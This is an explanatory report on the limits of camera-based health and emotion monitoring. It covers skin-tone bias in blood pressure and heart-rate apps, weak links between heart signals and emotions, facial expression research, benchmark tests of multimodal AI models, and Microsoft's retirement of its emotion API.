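Camera readings of low blood oxygen are hard to test. *Contactless Vital Signs Monitoring From Videos Recorded With Digital Cameras* notes that researchers can easily raise someone's heart rate with exercise, but can only partly control oxygen, by asking people to hold their breath or breathe less. In a typical test, reported in *Non-Contact Oxygen Saturation Measurement Using YCgCr Color Space with an RGB Camera*, ten healthy Koreans aged 23 to 31 held their breath for a minute, which lowered their saturation by an average of 10%. A brief drop in a healthy young volunteer is a poor substitute for low oxygen in an older patient with pneumonia. One of the few hospital tests, in a paediatric intensive care unit,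 found a correlation of 0.71 between camera and oximeter readings.

Skin tone also adds uncertainty. Even finger-clip oximeters can be less accurate on darker skin, and *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* describes contactless oximetry as an emerging method in which skin colour and the surroundings interact in poorly understood ways.

### Blood pressure

Blood pressure is much harder to get from a video, because a change in skin colour shows blood arriving but does not measure its force. Software has to infer the pressure from the shape of the pulse wave, usually with help from facts such as age and sex. *Estimating Blood Pressure with a Camera* (2025) describes one such model, trained on 143 people at rest. When the model flagged someone's systolic pressure (the peak as the heart contracts) as 130 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) or more, it was right 71% of the time. In that group, 48.3% of people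 had pressure that high, so a flag multiplied the odds by about 2.6. If the model performed equally well where only one person in five had high pressure, about 40% of its flags would be right. Some of its accuracy may come from age rather than the video, since older people tend to have higher blood pressure.

The international standard for automatic blood pressure cuffs requires the standard deviation of their errors to be no more than 8 mm Hg, and it has a second, stricter criterion. *Remote Photoplethysmography Technology for Blood Pressure and Hemoglobin Level Assessment* reports a standard deviation of 7.86 mm Hg for the systolic readings of a system called NervoScan, which narrowly meets the first criterion but not the second. That result comes from a study done to develop the algorithm, and such figures often worsen when other people test a product elsewhere.

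Lifelight, a commercial app made by the British company Xim, shows how large the change can be. *Contactless and Calibration-Free Blood Pressure and Pulse Rate Monitor* (Kapoor, Holman and Cohen, 2024) reports a validation of the app that Xim commissioned from an independent laboratory in Colorado. *Skin tone and diagnostic equity in contactless blood pressure screening* (Dasa and Davies, 2026) reports a test of the app in three hospitals in Kebbi State, Nigeria, on adults with type V or VI skin.

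| | Kapoor and colleagues, Colorado | Dasa and Davies, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 85 of 129 enrolled | 249 of 306 enrolled |
| Skin type V or VI | 17 of the 85 | Everyone |
| Lighting | Two photographic LED panels | Natural light, with a ring light if dim |
| Reference | Two trained observers with a stethoscope and cuff | Automatic cuff |
| Mean absolute error, systolic | 11.3 mm Hg, leaving out very high and very low pressures | 15.4 mm Hg |
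| High systolic pressure that the app caught | 70.1% | 4% (2 of 52 people) |
| Normal systolic pressure that it left alone | 71.7% | 99% |

Even in the Colorado study, the standard deviation of the systolic errors was 12.9 mm Hg, well above the limit of 8. The app also failed to produce two blood pressure readings in eight attempts for 40 of the 129 people, and the laboratory withdrew them from the study. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the app is still useful because its sensitivity and specificity fall within the ranges that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence found in a review of clinic measurements, home cuffs are often inaccurate too, and a phone might reach people who would never have their pressure checked. These are fair reasons to use the app to prompt a proper measurement. But about 31% of adults worldwide have high blood pressure, and at that rate only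 about 53% of the people it flagged would have it.

In Nigeria, the app classified systolic pressure no more accurately than labeling everyone normal would have. Of the 249 people with a reading, 197 had normal systolic pressure. The app also classified 197 people correctly, 195 with normal pressure and 2 with high pressure. It detected high systolic pressure in none of the 21 people with type VI skin who had it. It gave a reading for 90.8% of people with type V skin but only 68.9% of those with type VI.

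The average systolic error was close to zero, but individual readings were up to about 40 mm Hg too high or too low. One possible explanation is that software trained to keep its average error small reports a typical pressure when the pulse wave is too noisy to use. If it reports about 125 for nearly everyone, its errors mostly cancel out and few readings cross the threshold of 140.

Skin tone may be part of the cause, but the study had no comparison group with lighter skin. The two tests also differed in lighting, equipment and the number of attempts allowed. Dasa and Davies blame no single factor. They advise that a high reading from the app could send someone for a cuff measurement, but a normal reading should never replace one.

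The app's users had no way to see the problem. About 70% of patients rated its accuracy at least four out of five, and 93% of staff were willing to make it part of their work.

### Who appears in the test videos

Researchers develop most camera methods on a few public video collections, and the people in them are mostly light-skinned. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, reviewed 100 studies that used such collections to measure heart rate. The most popular, UBFC-rPPG, was used in 26% of the studies and has 42 one-minute videos, each of a different person. PURE, used in 17%, has ten people. The subjects in both are mainly white. Fewer than 5% of the studies used BP4D+, one of the few collections with much ethnic variety.

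The audit is limited because many of the collections record an ethnic label instead of skin tone, or neither. Bondarenko and colleagues had to translate labels such as "White" and "Asian" into ranges of skin tone, and they warn that this translation is imprecise.

They also cite a meta-analysis by Nowara and colleagues, in which the mean absolute error rose from 4.23 beats a minute for skin types I to V to 13.58 for type VI. (Liao and colleagues put the lower figure at about 3.4.) The overall error hides this gap when a dataset includes few dark-skinned people. If 5% of the people in a test have type VI skin, the overall error is 0.95 × 4.23 + 0.05 × 13.58, or about 4.7 beats a minute, and anyone who saw only that figure would think the method worked for everybody. Pooling types V and VI, which Liao and colleagues describe as common practice, hides part of the problem in the same way.

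Newer software reduces the accuracy gap between skin tones but does not eliminate it. *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods* (Dasari, Arul Prakash and colleagues, 2021) compared several approaches across skin tones. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, the error of older colour-based methods rose from 5.2 beats a minute for skin types I to III to 14.1 for types V and VI, while the error of neural networks rose from 6.0 to 9.5. Google's result is better still, probably because the team recruited at least a third of its participants from the group with the darkest skin and trained its model more on the hardest cases.

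Women are a small minority in some datasets and the majority in others. Bondarenko and colleagues report a slightly larger heart rate error for women than for men in one dataset (4.49 beats per minute versus 3.78), but this difference is small compared with the effect of dark skin.

### Test rooms and security cameras

Most test subjects sit about a metre from the camera, in steady light, and face it because a researcher asked them to. In *Inclusive Contactless Monitoring for Older Adults From Diverse Backgrounds*, Yakubu, Jafari and colleagues controlled conditions more tightly than most when they gathered videos to develop VitalSeer, a Canadian program. Their 48 participants put their chins on a rest inside a ring of lights, under a black cloth that blocked out the room. The team lists home surveillance cameras among the devices that could one day run the program.

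Researchers also choose whom to film. The Colorado test of Lifelight excluded people with an irregular heartbeat, heavy facial hair, rosacea or severe acne. The Nigerian test left out anyone who wore heavy makeup or could not keep still for 40 seconds. The Houston team turned away people with facial scars. These exclusions are sensible for a first trial, but a camera in a station would film these people too.

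Cameras get readings less often when researchers have less control over the conditions. Google's software returned a heart rate from 77.7% of laboratory videos and 43.1% of everyday ones, according to the preprint. Liao and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Savur and colleagues, in which tablets ran different software in the background while people used them at home, mostly to watch videos. That software got readings only 20% of the time. In both everyday studies, people were looking at a screen at close range, which makes measurement far easier than filming from a ceiling.

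Protopopov (2025), in *A Robust Remote Photoplethysmography Method*, criticises earlier researchers for testing in ideal conditions, with little movement and constant light. Some public datasets include harder conditions, such as 25 people filmed during tasks that included talking and cycling, and 18 people filmed in a car. None of the validation studies described here used stored security footage or filmed passers-by without their knowledge. Everyone had agreed to take part, and most could try again if the first reading failed. A surveillance system would have one chance with each person. If it discarded doubtful readings, as Google's does, it would probably return nothing for most people, but if it kept them, it would produce a number for everyone with no sign of which numbers were wrong.

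Distance is the only part of the problem that has been tested directly. *Non-contact transmittance photoplethysmographic imaging (PPGI) for long-distance cardiovascular monitoring* (2015) used a method that records light after it has passed through tissue, unlike an ordinary camera filming a face. The signal was weaker at long range, and small movements disturbed it more because each pixel covered a larger patch of skin. The method still identified every participant's heart rate, but it could not reliably time individual beats, which is necessary for measuring heart-rate variability.

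## Can stress or emotion be inferred from heart signals?

Heart signals indicate fairly well how activated someone's body is, but they are a poor guide to the cause. Experiments since the 1980s have found average differences in bodily signals between emotions, but the measurements overlap heavily, and some of the clearest differences are in signals that an ordinary camera can't record. Software that is claimed to detect stress has the same problem, because a heart races in much the same way before a speech as after climbing stairs.

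### What speeds up a heart

The heart's natural pacemaker would fire about 100 times a minute without nerve signals. The two main branches of the autonomic nervous system adjust that rate. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart through the vagus nerve, which is why most people's resting pulse is well below 100. The sympathetic branch speeds the heart up and makes it beat harder. Vagal signals take effect within about one beat, while sympathetic signals take several seconds, so quick changes from one beat to the next come mostly from the vagus. Breathing causes many of these changes because vagal signals weaken as a person inhales, which briefly speeds up the heart.

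Mendes (2016), in *Emotion and the Autonomic Nervous System*, points out that the main jobs of the autonomic nerves have little to do with emotion. The sympathetic branch sends oxygenated blood where the body needs it, such as to the muscles during exercise or to the skin in hot weather to shed heat. A fever raises the whole body's demand for oxygen. Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that restrains nerve activity, although its effect on the pulse is usually small and regular drinkers partly adapt to it. Excitement at a football match and fear of a dog both act through the same nerves.

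Mental states such as effort, attention, mind wandering and rumination also alter heart rate or skin conductance, according to Mendes. Heart-rate variability tends to fall when people concentrate, reliably enough that some psychologists use it to measure mental effort. Skin conductance reacts to slight changes in feeling, but it rises in both anger and enthusiasm.

### Do emotions have distinct bodily patterns?

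The classic experimental case for distinct patterns is *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions* (Ekman, Levenson and Friesen, 1983). The participants were 12 professional actors and four scientists who worked on facial expression. In one task, they followed instructions to contract particular facial muscles, without being told which emotion the expression showed, and held the expression for ten seconds. In the other, they relived a past emotion for 30 seconds. The team recorded heart rate, finger temperature, skin resistance and forearm muscle tension.

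Across the two tasks, heart rate rose by an average of 8.0 beats a minute in anger, 8.0 in fear and 2.6 in happiness. Heart rate could therefore distinguish anger from happiness, but not from fear. In the facial task, fingers were colder in fear than in anger, so finger temperature distinguished the two. The differences were small (anger warmed the fingers by about a tenth of a degree), and a colour camera does not measure temperature.

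Ekman and colleagues also selected their data, keeping a facial trial only if the person had made exactly the right expression, and a relived emotion only if the person had felt it fairly strongly and felt nothing else as strongly. That left 86.5% of the data from the facial task and 55.8% from the relived-emotion task. When they put the rejected data back, they could still tell positive emotions from negative ones, but could no longer tell the negative emotions apart. They concluded that experimenters must verify that an emotion has occurred. That is good advice for a laboratory, but a monitoring system also has to work when people's feelings are mixed or faint.

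Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, pooled about 200 laboratory studies of healthy adults to test whether each emotion has a distinct pattern of bodily changes. They measured the change from a resting baseline as an effect size, *d*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation. If heart rates have a standard deviation of 11 beats a minute, a *d* of 0.52 is a rise of about six beats a minute. They then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the average bodily changes in 241 experimental conditions.

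| Condition | Change in heart rate (*d*) | Change in heart-rate variability (*d*) | Conditions the classifier named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | −0.18 | 46 of 75 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.45 | 4 of 37 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | −0.02 | 14 of 43 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.19 | 5 of 39 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | −0.09 | 2 of 29 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.09 | 5 of 18 |

Heart rate rose in four of the five emotions, which supports its use as a rough sign of arousal, but the rises overlap. If the rise varies between episodes by one standard deviation in both anger and happiness, a random episode of anger would show a larger rise than a random episode of happiness only about 55% of the time. None of the changes in heart rate variability was statistically distinguishable from zero, though each average rests on fewer than ten results. Results also differed between studies, and chance would not explain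 about 83% of the variation in the heart rate results for fear.

The classifier was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5%. A program that answered "anger" every time would have been right in 75. One weakness of the test was that most studies had recorded only a few of the signals, leaving more than half the values missing. The team filled the gaps with the kind of algorithm that film services use to predict a customer's ratings. Even so, the result does little to support the claim that a specific emotion can be read from the heart alone.

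### The case for fingerprints since Ekman

Several researchers have found more support for inferring emotion from bodily signals. Sylvia Kreibig's 2010 review of 134 publications, *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, concluded that bodily responses are considerably specific to particular emotions when researchers distinguish subtypes of each. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, Kreibig found that heart rate rises and heart rate variability falls in most studies of anger. Siegel and colleagues object that the review reported the most common direction of change without weighting studies by size, so a study of ten people could count as much as one of a hundred. In their own pooled figures, the fall in variability during anger is not clearly different from zero.

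Dividing emotions into subtypes may save the theory, but it makes them harder for software to recognize. Mendes describes an experiment in which people watched videos of either painful injuries or blood, pus and vomit. Both groups said "disgust" best described what they felt, and both tensed the facial muscle that researchers associate with it. Heart rate slowed in those who watched the injuries and sped up in the others. Software that treats disgust as one state would have to count both changes as signs of it.

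Other teams combine many signals and let a classifier look for a pattern. Kragel and Labar (2013), in *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions*, recorded heart, breathing, skin and stomach signals, and their classifier could tell emotions apart, as could an earlier one by Stephens and colleagues. But Siegel and colleagues note that the two sets of patterns did not match, even though the experiments used the same methods, music and films. A classifier can succeed within one experiment by learning something particular to it. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* adds that researchers usually pick stimuli that separate the emotions as cleanly as possible, an advantage nobody has outside the laboratory.

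A later study, *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, offers some support for emotion-related patterns. Software identified recurring bodily states without being given information about which film clip people were watching, and these states clustered in some emotional clips more than others. However, everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the sequence itself may have contributed. The participants were healthy older adults, most of them white and highly educated.

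Defenders of fingerprints also argue that emotions produced in laboratories are too weak to reveal them. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* lists the difficulty of capturing intense events among these defenders' explanations for inconsistent results. They may be right, since ethics committees would not let researchers frighten volunteers as badly as a robbery would. Siegel and colleagues checked whether the quality of the experiment mattered, including how thoroughly it provoked the emotion, but this accounted for only about 5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in anger and 4% in happiness. Terror may still have a recognisable pattern, but most commercial monitoring looks for the milder feelings of an ordinary day, which laboratories can produce quite well.

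### From arousal to stress

Stress is a broader target than any one emotion, and researchers have a standard way of producing it, the Trier Social Stress Test, which psychologists at the University of Trier in Germany developed in the early 1990s. A volunteer prepares a short speech, often for an imaginary job interview, and delivers it to a panel trained not to smile or nod. The volunteer then counts backwards aloud in awkward steps while the panel points out mistakes. Most people find this unpleasant, and their hearts speed up.

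The test also makes people talk and think hard, and usually stand. A classifier that learns to tell it apart from ten minutes of quiet sitting may be detecting speech or posture rather than stress, and a high accuracy score would not rule that out. A better comparison has people stand and talk about something easy with no panel watching.

Researchers don't agree on where stress ends and emotion begins. Siegel and colleagues left out studies labelled "stress" when the procedure matched no particular emotion. If participants were harassed while performing a task, they classified the study as anger, because other researchers had used the same procedure to produce anger. Mendes remarks that stress and emotion researchers often run similar experiments but interpret them differently. When a product reports "stress" from a raised pulse, its makers have therefore chosen one of several possible labels.

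A fall in heart-rate variability may reflect effort as well as distress. Mendes describes a study by Croizet and colleagues in which students took a test of intellectual ability, some of them after a reminder of a negative stereotype about their group. Heart-rate variability fell in both groups. Among the students who were reminded, those with larger falls did worse on the test. Among the others, those with larger falls tended to do better, although this link was not statistically significant. The fall seems to have come from distress in the first group and effort in the second. In another experiment that Mendes cites, people whose variability fell more made more accurate judgements. An employer who treated such a fall as a sign of strain might be flagging the staff who were concentrating best.

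### New people, new data and ordinary days

A stress detector can appear very accurate in testing because its training data include the people it is tested on. Suppose Ann's heart rate is 58 beats per minute when she is calm and 66 when she is stressed, and Ben's is 74 and 82. Software trained on both of them can learn that 58 and 74 mean calm while 66 and 82 mean stressed, and it will score 100% on further recordings of Ann and Ben. But it will misclassify both states of a new person, Carla, whose heart rate is 66 when she is calm and 74 when she is stressed.

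Real models use more signals and make less dramatic mistakes, but the same problem affects them. Testers who shuffle everyone's recordings together before splitting them into training and test sets will overstate how well the software handles people it wasn't trained on. It is fairer to hold out all of a person's data until the test. A test on data that another laboratory collected with other equipment and another stressful task is harder still, since a model may have learned patterns specific to one laboratory. Kragel and LaBar's patterns didn't match those of Stephens and colleagues even though the stimuli were the same, which shows that this risk is real.

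In daily life, no experimenter is there to induce stress, so testers can't assume who is stressed and when. They have to ask people how they feel. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) observe in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* that earlier experiments found little agreement between reported feelings and autonomic responses, so when software and self-report disagree, testers can't be sure which is wrong.

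Talking and movement also disturb camera readings. Someone who is arguing or pacing is probably both talking and moving, so a camera may lose the signal when it is most needed to detect stress.

### How well a camera measures variability

Many stress products rely on heart-rate variability, which cameras measure much less accurately than heart rate. In *The Evaluation of Remote Monitoring Technology Across Participants With Different Skin Tones* (2023), Talukdar, De Deus and Sehgal compared pulse-reading software with a finger sensor, using 332 videos, each about a minute long, of 94 people. Two of the three researchers work for Vastmindz, a London company. They reported a mean absolute error of 22.49 milliseconds for RMSSD, a measure of variability based on how much the time between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next.

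Healthy adults at rest have an average RMSSD of around 40 milliseconds, with typical values from about 20 to 75. The camera's average error is more than half of that average. A person with fairly high variability (a true value of 50) could easily get a reading of 28, and a person with fairly low variability (a true value of 28) could get a reading of 50. An interpreter might then call the first person stressed and the second relaxed.

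Changes within one person are just as hard to detect. Suppose a stressful meeting lowers someone's RMSSD from 40 to 30. If the camera's errors follow a bell curve and are independent, an average error of 22.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 28 for one reading and 40 for the difference between two. The camera would then show a fall only about 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time it would show a rise, as if the person had become more relaxed. The camera would do better if it tended to err in the same direction for the same person, because some of the error would then cancel out.

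Better footage did not reduce the error much. It was still 21.19 milliseconds in the videos with what Talukdar and colleagues call perfect signal quality. The error was also similar across skin tones, at 24 milliseconds for the lightest group, 22 for the middle group and 20 for the darkest. Some of it may come from the reference, which was a finger sensor rather than an ECG, but the team had already removed recordings with a poor reference signal and those from which the software could not estimate a heart rate.

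Talukdar and colleagues conclude that their method reaches acceptable agreement on all measures, including RMSSD. Before the test, they set targets for heart rate, the average interval between beats and another variability measure, SDNN, but not for RMSSD. Their average interval was off by only 9.49 milliseconds, but RMSSD depends on the timing of each beat, so that small error does not show that their RMSSD is accurate.

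### The best conditions for the technique

The errors in RMSSD mostly cancelled out across the group, leaving an average signed error of only 1.38 milliseconds. So repeated measurement can recover information that a single reading loses. In the meeting example, averaging 16 readings from calm periods and 16 from stressful ones would cut the standard deviation of the difference from 40 to 10 milliseconds, and the camera would show the fall about 84% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the person returns to much the same state each time. A willing user who measures at the same hour, sitting down and before coffee, comes closest to satisfying the second condition.

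A personal baseline solves Carla's problem. Once software has recorded her calm heart rate as 66 beats per minute, it can report that 74 is eight beats above her normal rate instead of comparing her with Ann or Ben. The baseline needs updating because fitness, illness and medication all change it, and even then it shows only how far her heart rate is from normal.

Combining signals can narrow down the cause of a change in heart rate. A motion sensor can rule out climbing stairs, and a thermometer can point to a fever. Skin conductance is especially useful because it depends on the sympathetic branch, while heart rate depends on both the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists it, along with pupil size, among the measures that track arousal most specifically. Mendes warns that combining measures helps mainly when they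 aren't strongly correlated. Pulse, heart rate variability and breathing measured from one face video don't meet that condition, since poor lighting can distort all three.

Context helps more than any extra sensor. Mendes gives the example of a volunteer waiting for an electric shock. If skin conductance rises, the cause is probably fear or alertness to the threat, and almost certainly not happiness or disgust. A person who uses a stress app at home can supply similar context by noting an argument or a run for the bus. But an app that keeps asking users how they feel may change the readings it is meant to explain. When Mendes and Kassam provoked anger in volunteers and asked only some of them to report their feelings, the hearts of those who gave no reports worked harder, while those who did report had a larger rise in blood vessel resistance.

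## Can emotion be read from a face?

Software can detect many facial movements and can often predict how an onlooker would label an expression, but the onlooker may be wrong about what the person feels. When researchers provoke an emotion and film the face, the expression that textbooks pair with that emotion appears in only a minority of episodes. Few studies have counted how often the expression appears without the emotion.

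### From a picture to a label

Facial emotion software first finds the face in a picture and marks points on it, such as the corners of the mouth. Some programs then score muscle movements with the Facial Action Coding System and apply a rule, such as counting raised cheeks with raised lip corners as happiness. Most newer programs instead use a neural network trained on thousands of pictures that people have labelled "happy", "angry" and so on. The network learns whatever patterns go with each label.

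The network gives each label a raw score, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages. If happiness scores 2, neutral 1 and anger 0, the formula gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The percentages always add up to 100, so even a face that fits none of the labels is assigned one. The 67% is the network's estimate of the chance that a human labeller would have chosen "happy", not the chance that the person is happy.

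The labellers usually know nothing about the person except the picture, and they often disagree. In AffectNet, a widely used collection of faces from the web, 36,000 pictures each had two labellers, who chose the same label for only about 61% of the pictures. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) complain in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that researchers habitually call this sort of agreement "accuracy". Suppose 100 people scowl at a screen and every labeller calls them angry, but only 30 are angry and the rest are concentrating. Software that always answers "angry" would match the labels 100% of the time but the people's actual feelings only 30% of the time.

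### What the two sides dispute

Ekman's successors now accept that an angry person doesn't always make the same face. In the basic-emotion view, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, expressions vary around a prototype. For anger, the prototype is furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, any of which may be missing on a given occasion. Supporters attribute larger departures, such as smiling in anger, to a culture's rules about which feelings to show, a deliberate effort to hide them, or a local "dialect" of expression.

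Critics think this variation in expression is part of the emotion itself. They argue that people express anger differently with a boss, a child or a stranger because the expression serves a different purpose each time, and that no single version is standard.

Both camps therefore accept that facial expressions vary, but they disagree about how much and why. The reason matters less to anyone buying the software. If an employee smiles at a rude customer because the job requires it, that is consistent with the basic-emotion view, but the camera still records a smile that may not match what the employee feels.

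### How often the expected face appears

Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of adults in industrialised countries, people in small remote societies, infants and children, and people blind from birth. Some of the five researchers had assumed a fixed link between face and feeling in their own earlier papers, which they cite as examples of the mistake. They asked whether an observer can safely infer an emotion from a face. This is possible only if people reliably make the face when they feel the emotion and seldom make it otherwise, the pattern holds across situations and cultures, and something better than another person's guess confirms the emotion.

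Much of their evidence on adults came from an earlier meta-analysis by two Spanish psychologists, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who pooled 47 studies of 3,599 people. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% for individual emotions. Studies outside the laboratory also gave the theory little support. In one, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which many psychologists treat as the mark of real happiness. All eight were interacting with someone at the time.

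Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, examined how often emotions occur together with the facial expressions they are predicted to produce. The average rate was 0.13 when they counted only full expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

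When researchers asked students in several countries to show how they would express an emotion, the poses came much closer to the faces the theory predicts than spontaneous expressions did. It seems that people share beliefs about what anger looks like but don't match them very closely when they are angry. Software trained on posed pictures therefore learns what people believe emotions look like.

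Few studies report how often a facial expression appears without the corresponding emotion, so neither review could calculate a rate, but there are many individual examples. Experimenters gave preschool children a wrapped present that turned out to be something like a broken pair of sunglasses, and the children made themselves smile and said thank you. People can also produce Duchenne smiles at will.

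How reliably a scowl indicates anger also depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose somebody in an office is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and people scowl in 19% of those angry moments, or 19 times. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, because they are concentrating or the light is bad, that adds 45 scowls, and only 30% of all scowls accompany anger. If they scowl in just 1% of the other moments, the share rises to 68%. In both cases, software that relies on scowls misses the 81 angry moments without one.

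### The replies

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, accept Durán and Fernández-Dols's numbers but reject their conclusion. They estimate that the association between emotions and predicted facial signals is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in that field and in personality research.

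A correlation of 0.30 between facial expressions and feelings is hard to explain if the two are unrelated, but it is a weak basis for judging one person. If feelings and expressions both follow bell curves and you pick two people at random, the one with the stronger expression will have the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The broadest evidence for universal expressions comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues. They used a neural network to score 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and other software to identify the setting, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. Each expression tended to occur in particular settings, and about 70% of that pattern held across 12 regions of the world.

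This is strong evidence that expressions are not arbitrary local customs, and unlike laboratory evidence, it comes from ordinary life. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, so "awe" in the study means a face that those raters would call awe. The 70% describes how alike the regions are, so it would be just as high if only a small minority of people at fireworks displays made the face, as long as that minority was similar everywhere.

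Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, however, describes a study in which professional actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably stand for the same emotion. The actors were portraying feelings and may not have had them.

### Race, culture, age and disability

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Microsoft's and the Chinese service Face++. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when the expression was ambiguous, though the gap closed as smiles widened. One set of sports portraits can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. An ordinary benchmark might not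 reveal it, because if the labellers see anger in Black faces that isn't there, software that copies them scores higher.

Evidence on whether facial expressions are shared across cultures depends heavily on the experimental method. Participants usually match a posed photograph to a word from a short list, and people from very different societies tend to agree on the matches. Barrett and colleagues note that this method also produces agreement about invented emotions with invented expressions, probably in part because participants can rule out words that fit other faces. Other experiments avoid the list by asking participants to pose the expressions themselves. Students in Canada, Gabon, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States posed fairly similar faces for anger, fear and surprise, less similar ones for happiness, and still less similar ones for disgust and sadness.

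*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) reports tests of five facial emotion programs on pictures of children. The programs correctly labelled 66% to 96% of posed studio portraits, but only 49% to 64% of a more varied set of 1,192 pictures. Some of that drop would probably occur with adults too, since varied pictures are harder to label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age.

Some disabilities can make a face a poor guide to what a person feels. Parkinson's disease stiffens the facial muscles, so a person who is enjoying a conversation may look blank or sad to software and to strangers. Facial paralysis can make a smile lopsided. Dementia can cause errors at an earlier step, when software locates the facial features. Babak Taati and colleagues found in 2019 that facial analysis programs did this less accurately for older people with dementia than for healthy older people.

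### What current AI models are scored against

General-purpose AI models that accept pictures can now label facial expressions without special training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 11,072 pictures from four older collections, giving them a list of possible answers. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the collection's label 61.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched it 23.2% of the time, not far above the 12.5% to 14.3% expected from guessing, and often answered "neutral" when the picture was blurry. Most models scored above 80 out of 100 on happiness, but 18 of the 20 scored below 10 on contempt.

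Scores like these depend partly on the prompt. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. Its creators had concluded that vision-language models did little better than chance. However, one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to list 22 more that it had not detected. Under that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under another prompt without the quota, it scored 0.432.

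Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven freely downloadable models one yes-or-no question per emotion and recorded the probability each gave to "yes". On the five emotions that the experts rated most consistently, the models' agreement with an individual expert averaged 0.553. Agreement between two experts was 0.468, so by this measure the models did better than a second expert. The average of three experts scored slightly higher (0.563), and only one model exceeded that.

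That result is impressive, but it concerns only how observers interpret faces. An image generator made all the portraits, so none of them showed a real person's emotions. Agreement among the observers was also low, at 0.202 across all 40 emotions. For one portrait, one expert rated "relief" at the maximum of 7 and two rated it absent.

When observers supply the correct answers, a system's score measures its agreement with them, even if the people being judged were filmed doing a real task. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe the emotions of people making bird feeders with a robot's help, then compared its descriptions with those of paid observers. The similarity was 0.860, where 1 means identical in meaning. An older system that combined an emotion classifier with an object detector scored 0.771.

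The measure is lenient enough that the older system scored 0.771 with answers such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". Much of the newer model's lead also came from naming objects. When Hong and colleagues compared only the emotion words, they found no statistically significant difference between the two systems.

Researchers rarely test a model against what people say they feel, and the clearest recent test uses voices and transcripts, not faces. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. On arousal, or how activated the speakers were, the best audio model agreed moderately well with observers (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all with the speakers themselves (0.03). Agreement with speakers about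 whether the feeling was pleasant was higher, at around 0.3, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 when the subject mattered a great deal to them. So observers' labels can be a fair guide to pleasantness when people talk about something important to them, but in these monologues they were no guide to arousal, which many monitoring products try to measure.

Better models won't fix this while the labels stay the same. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists recent benchmarks, many of which reuse older datasets. One benchmark with 6,500 questions draws partly on IEMOCAP, a set of conversations performed by actors.

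### Microsoft's withdrawal and what is still on sale

Microsoft once sold an Emotion API, a service that other companies' software could use to get an emotion label for a face. On its web page, which Barrett and colleagues quote, Microsoft claimed that the service's eight emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". The company reversed course in June 2022, citing a lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and demographic groups, and heightened privacy concerns (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* also listed the risk that customers would use the labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

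Microsoft closed its facial emotion recognition to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. It kept the capability for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This exception is easier to defend than most uses because a blind user wants to know what a sighted person would see, which is what observers' labels record.

Microsoft's withdrawal was narrower than the headlines suggested. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that it covered only the Azure Face service, and that Microsoft's promise to "carefully analyse" other emotion products is much weaker than a promise to stop selling them. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* now lists emotion and gender as retired but smile and age only as limited, and customers with a "responsible use case"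 can request those two by email.

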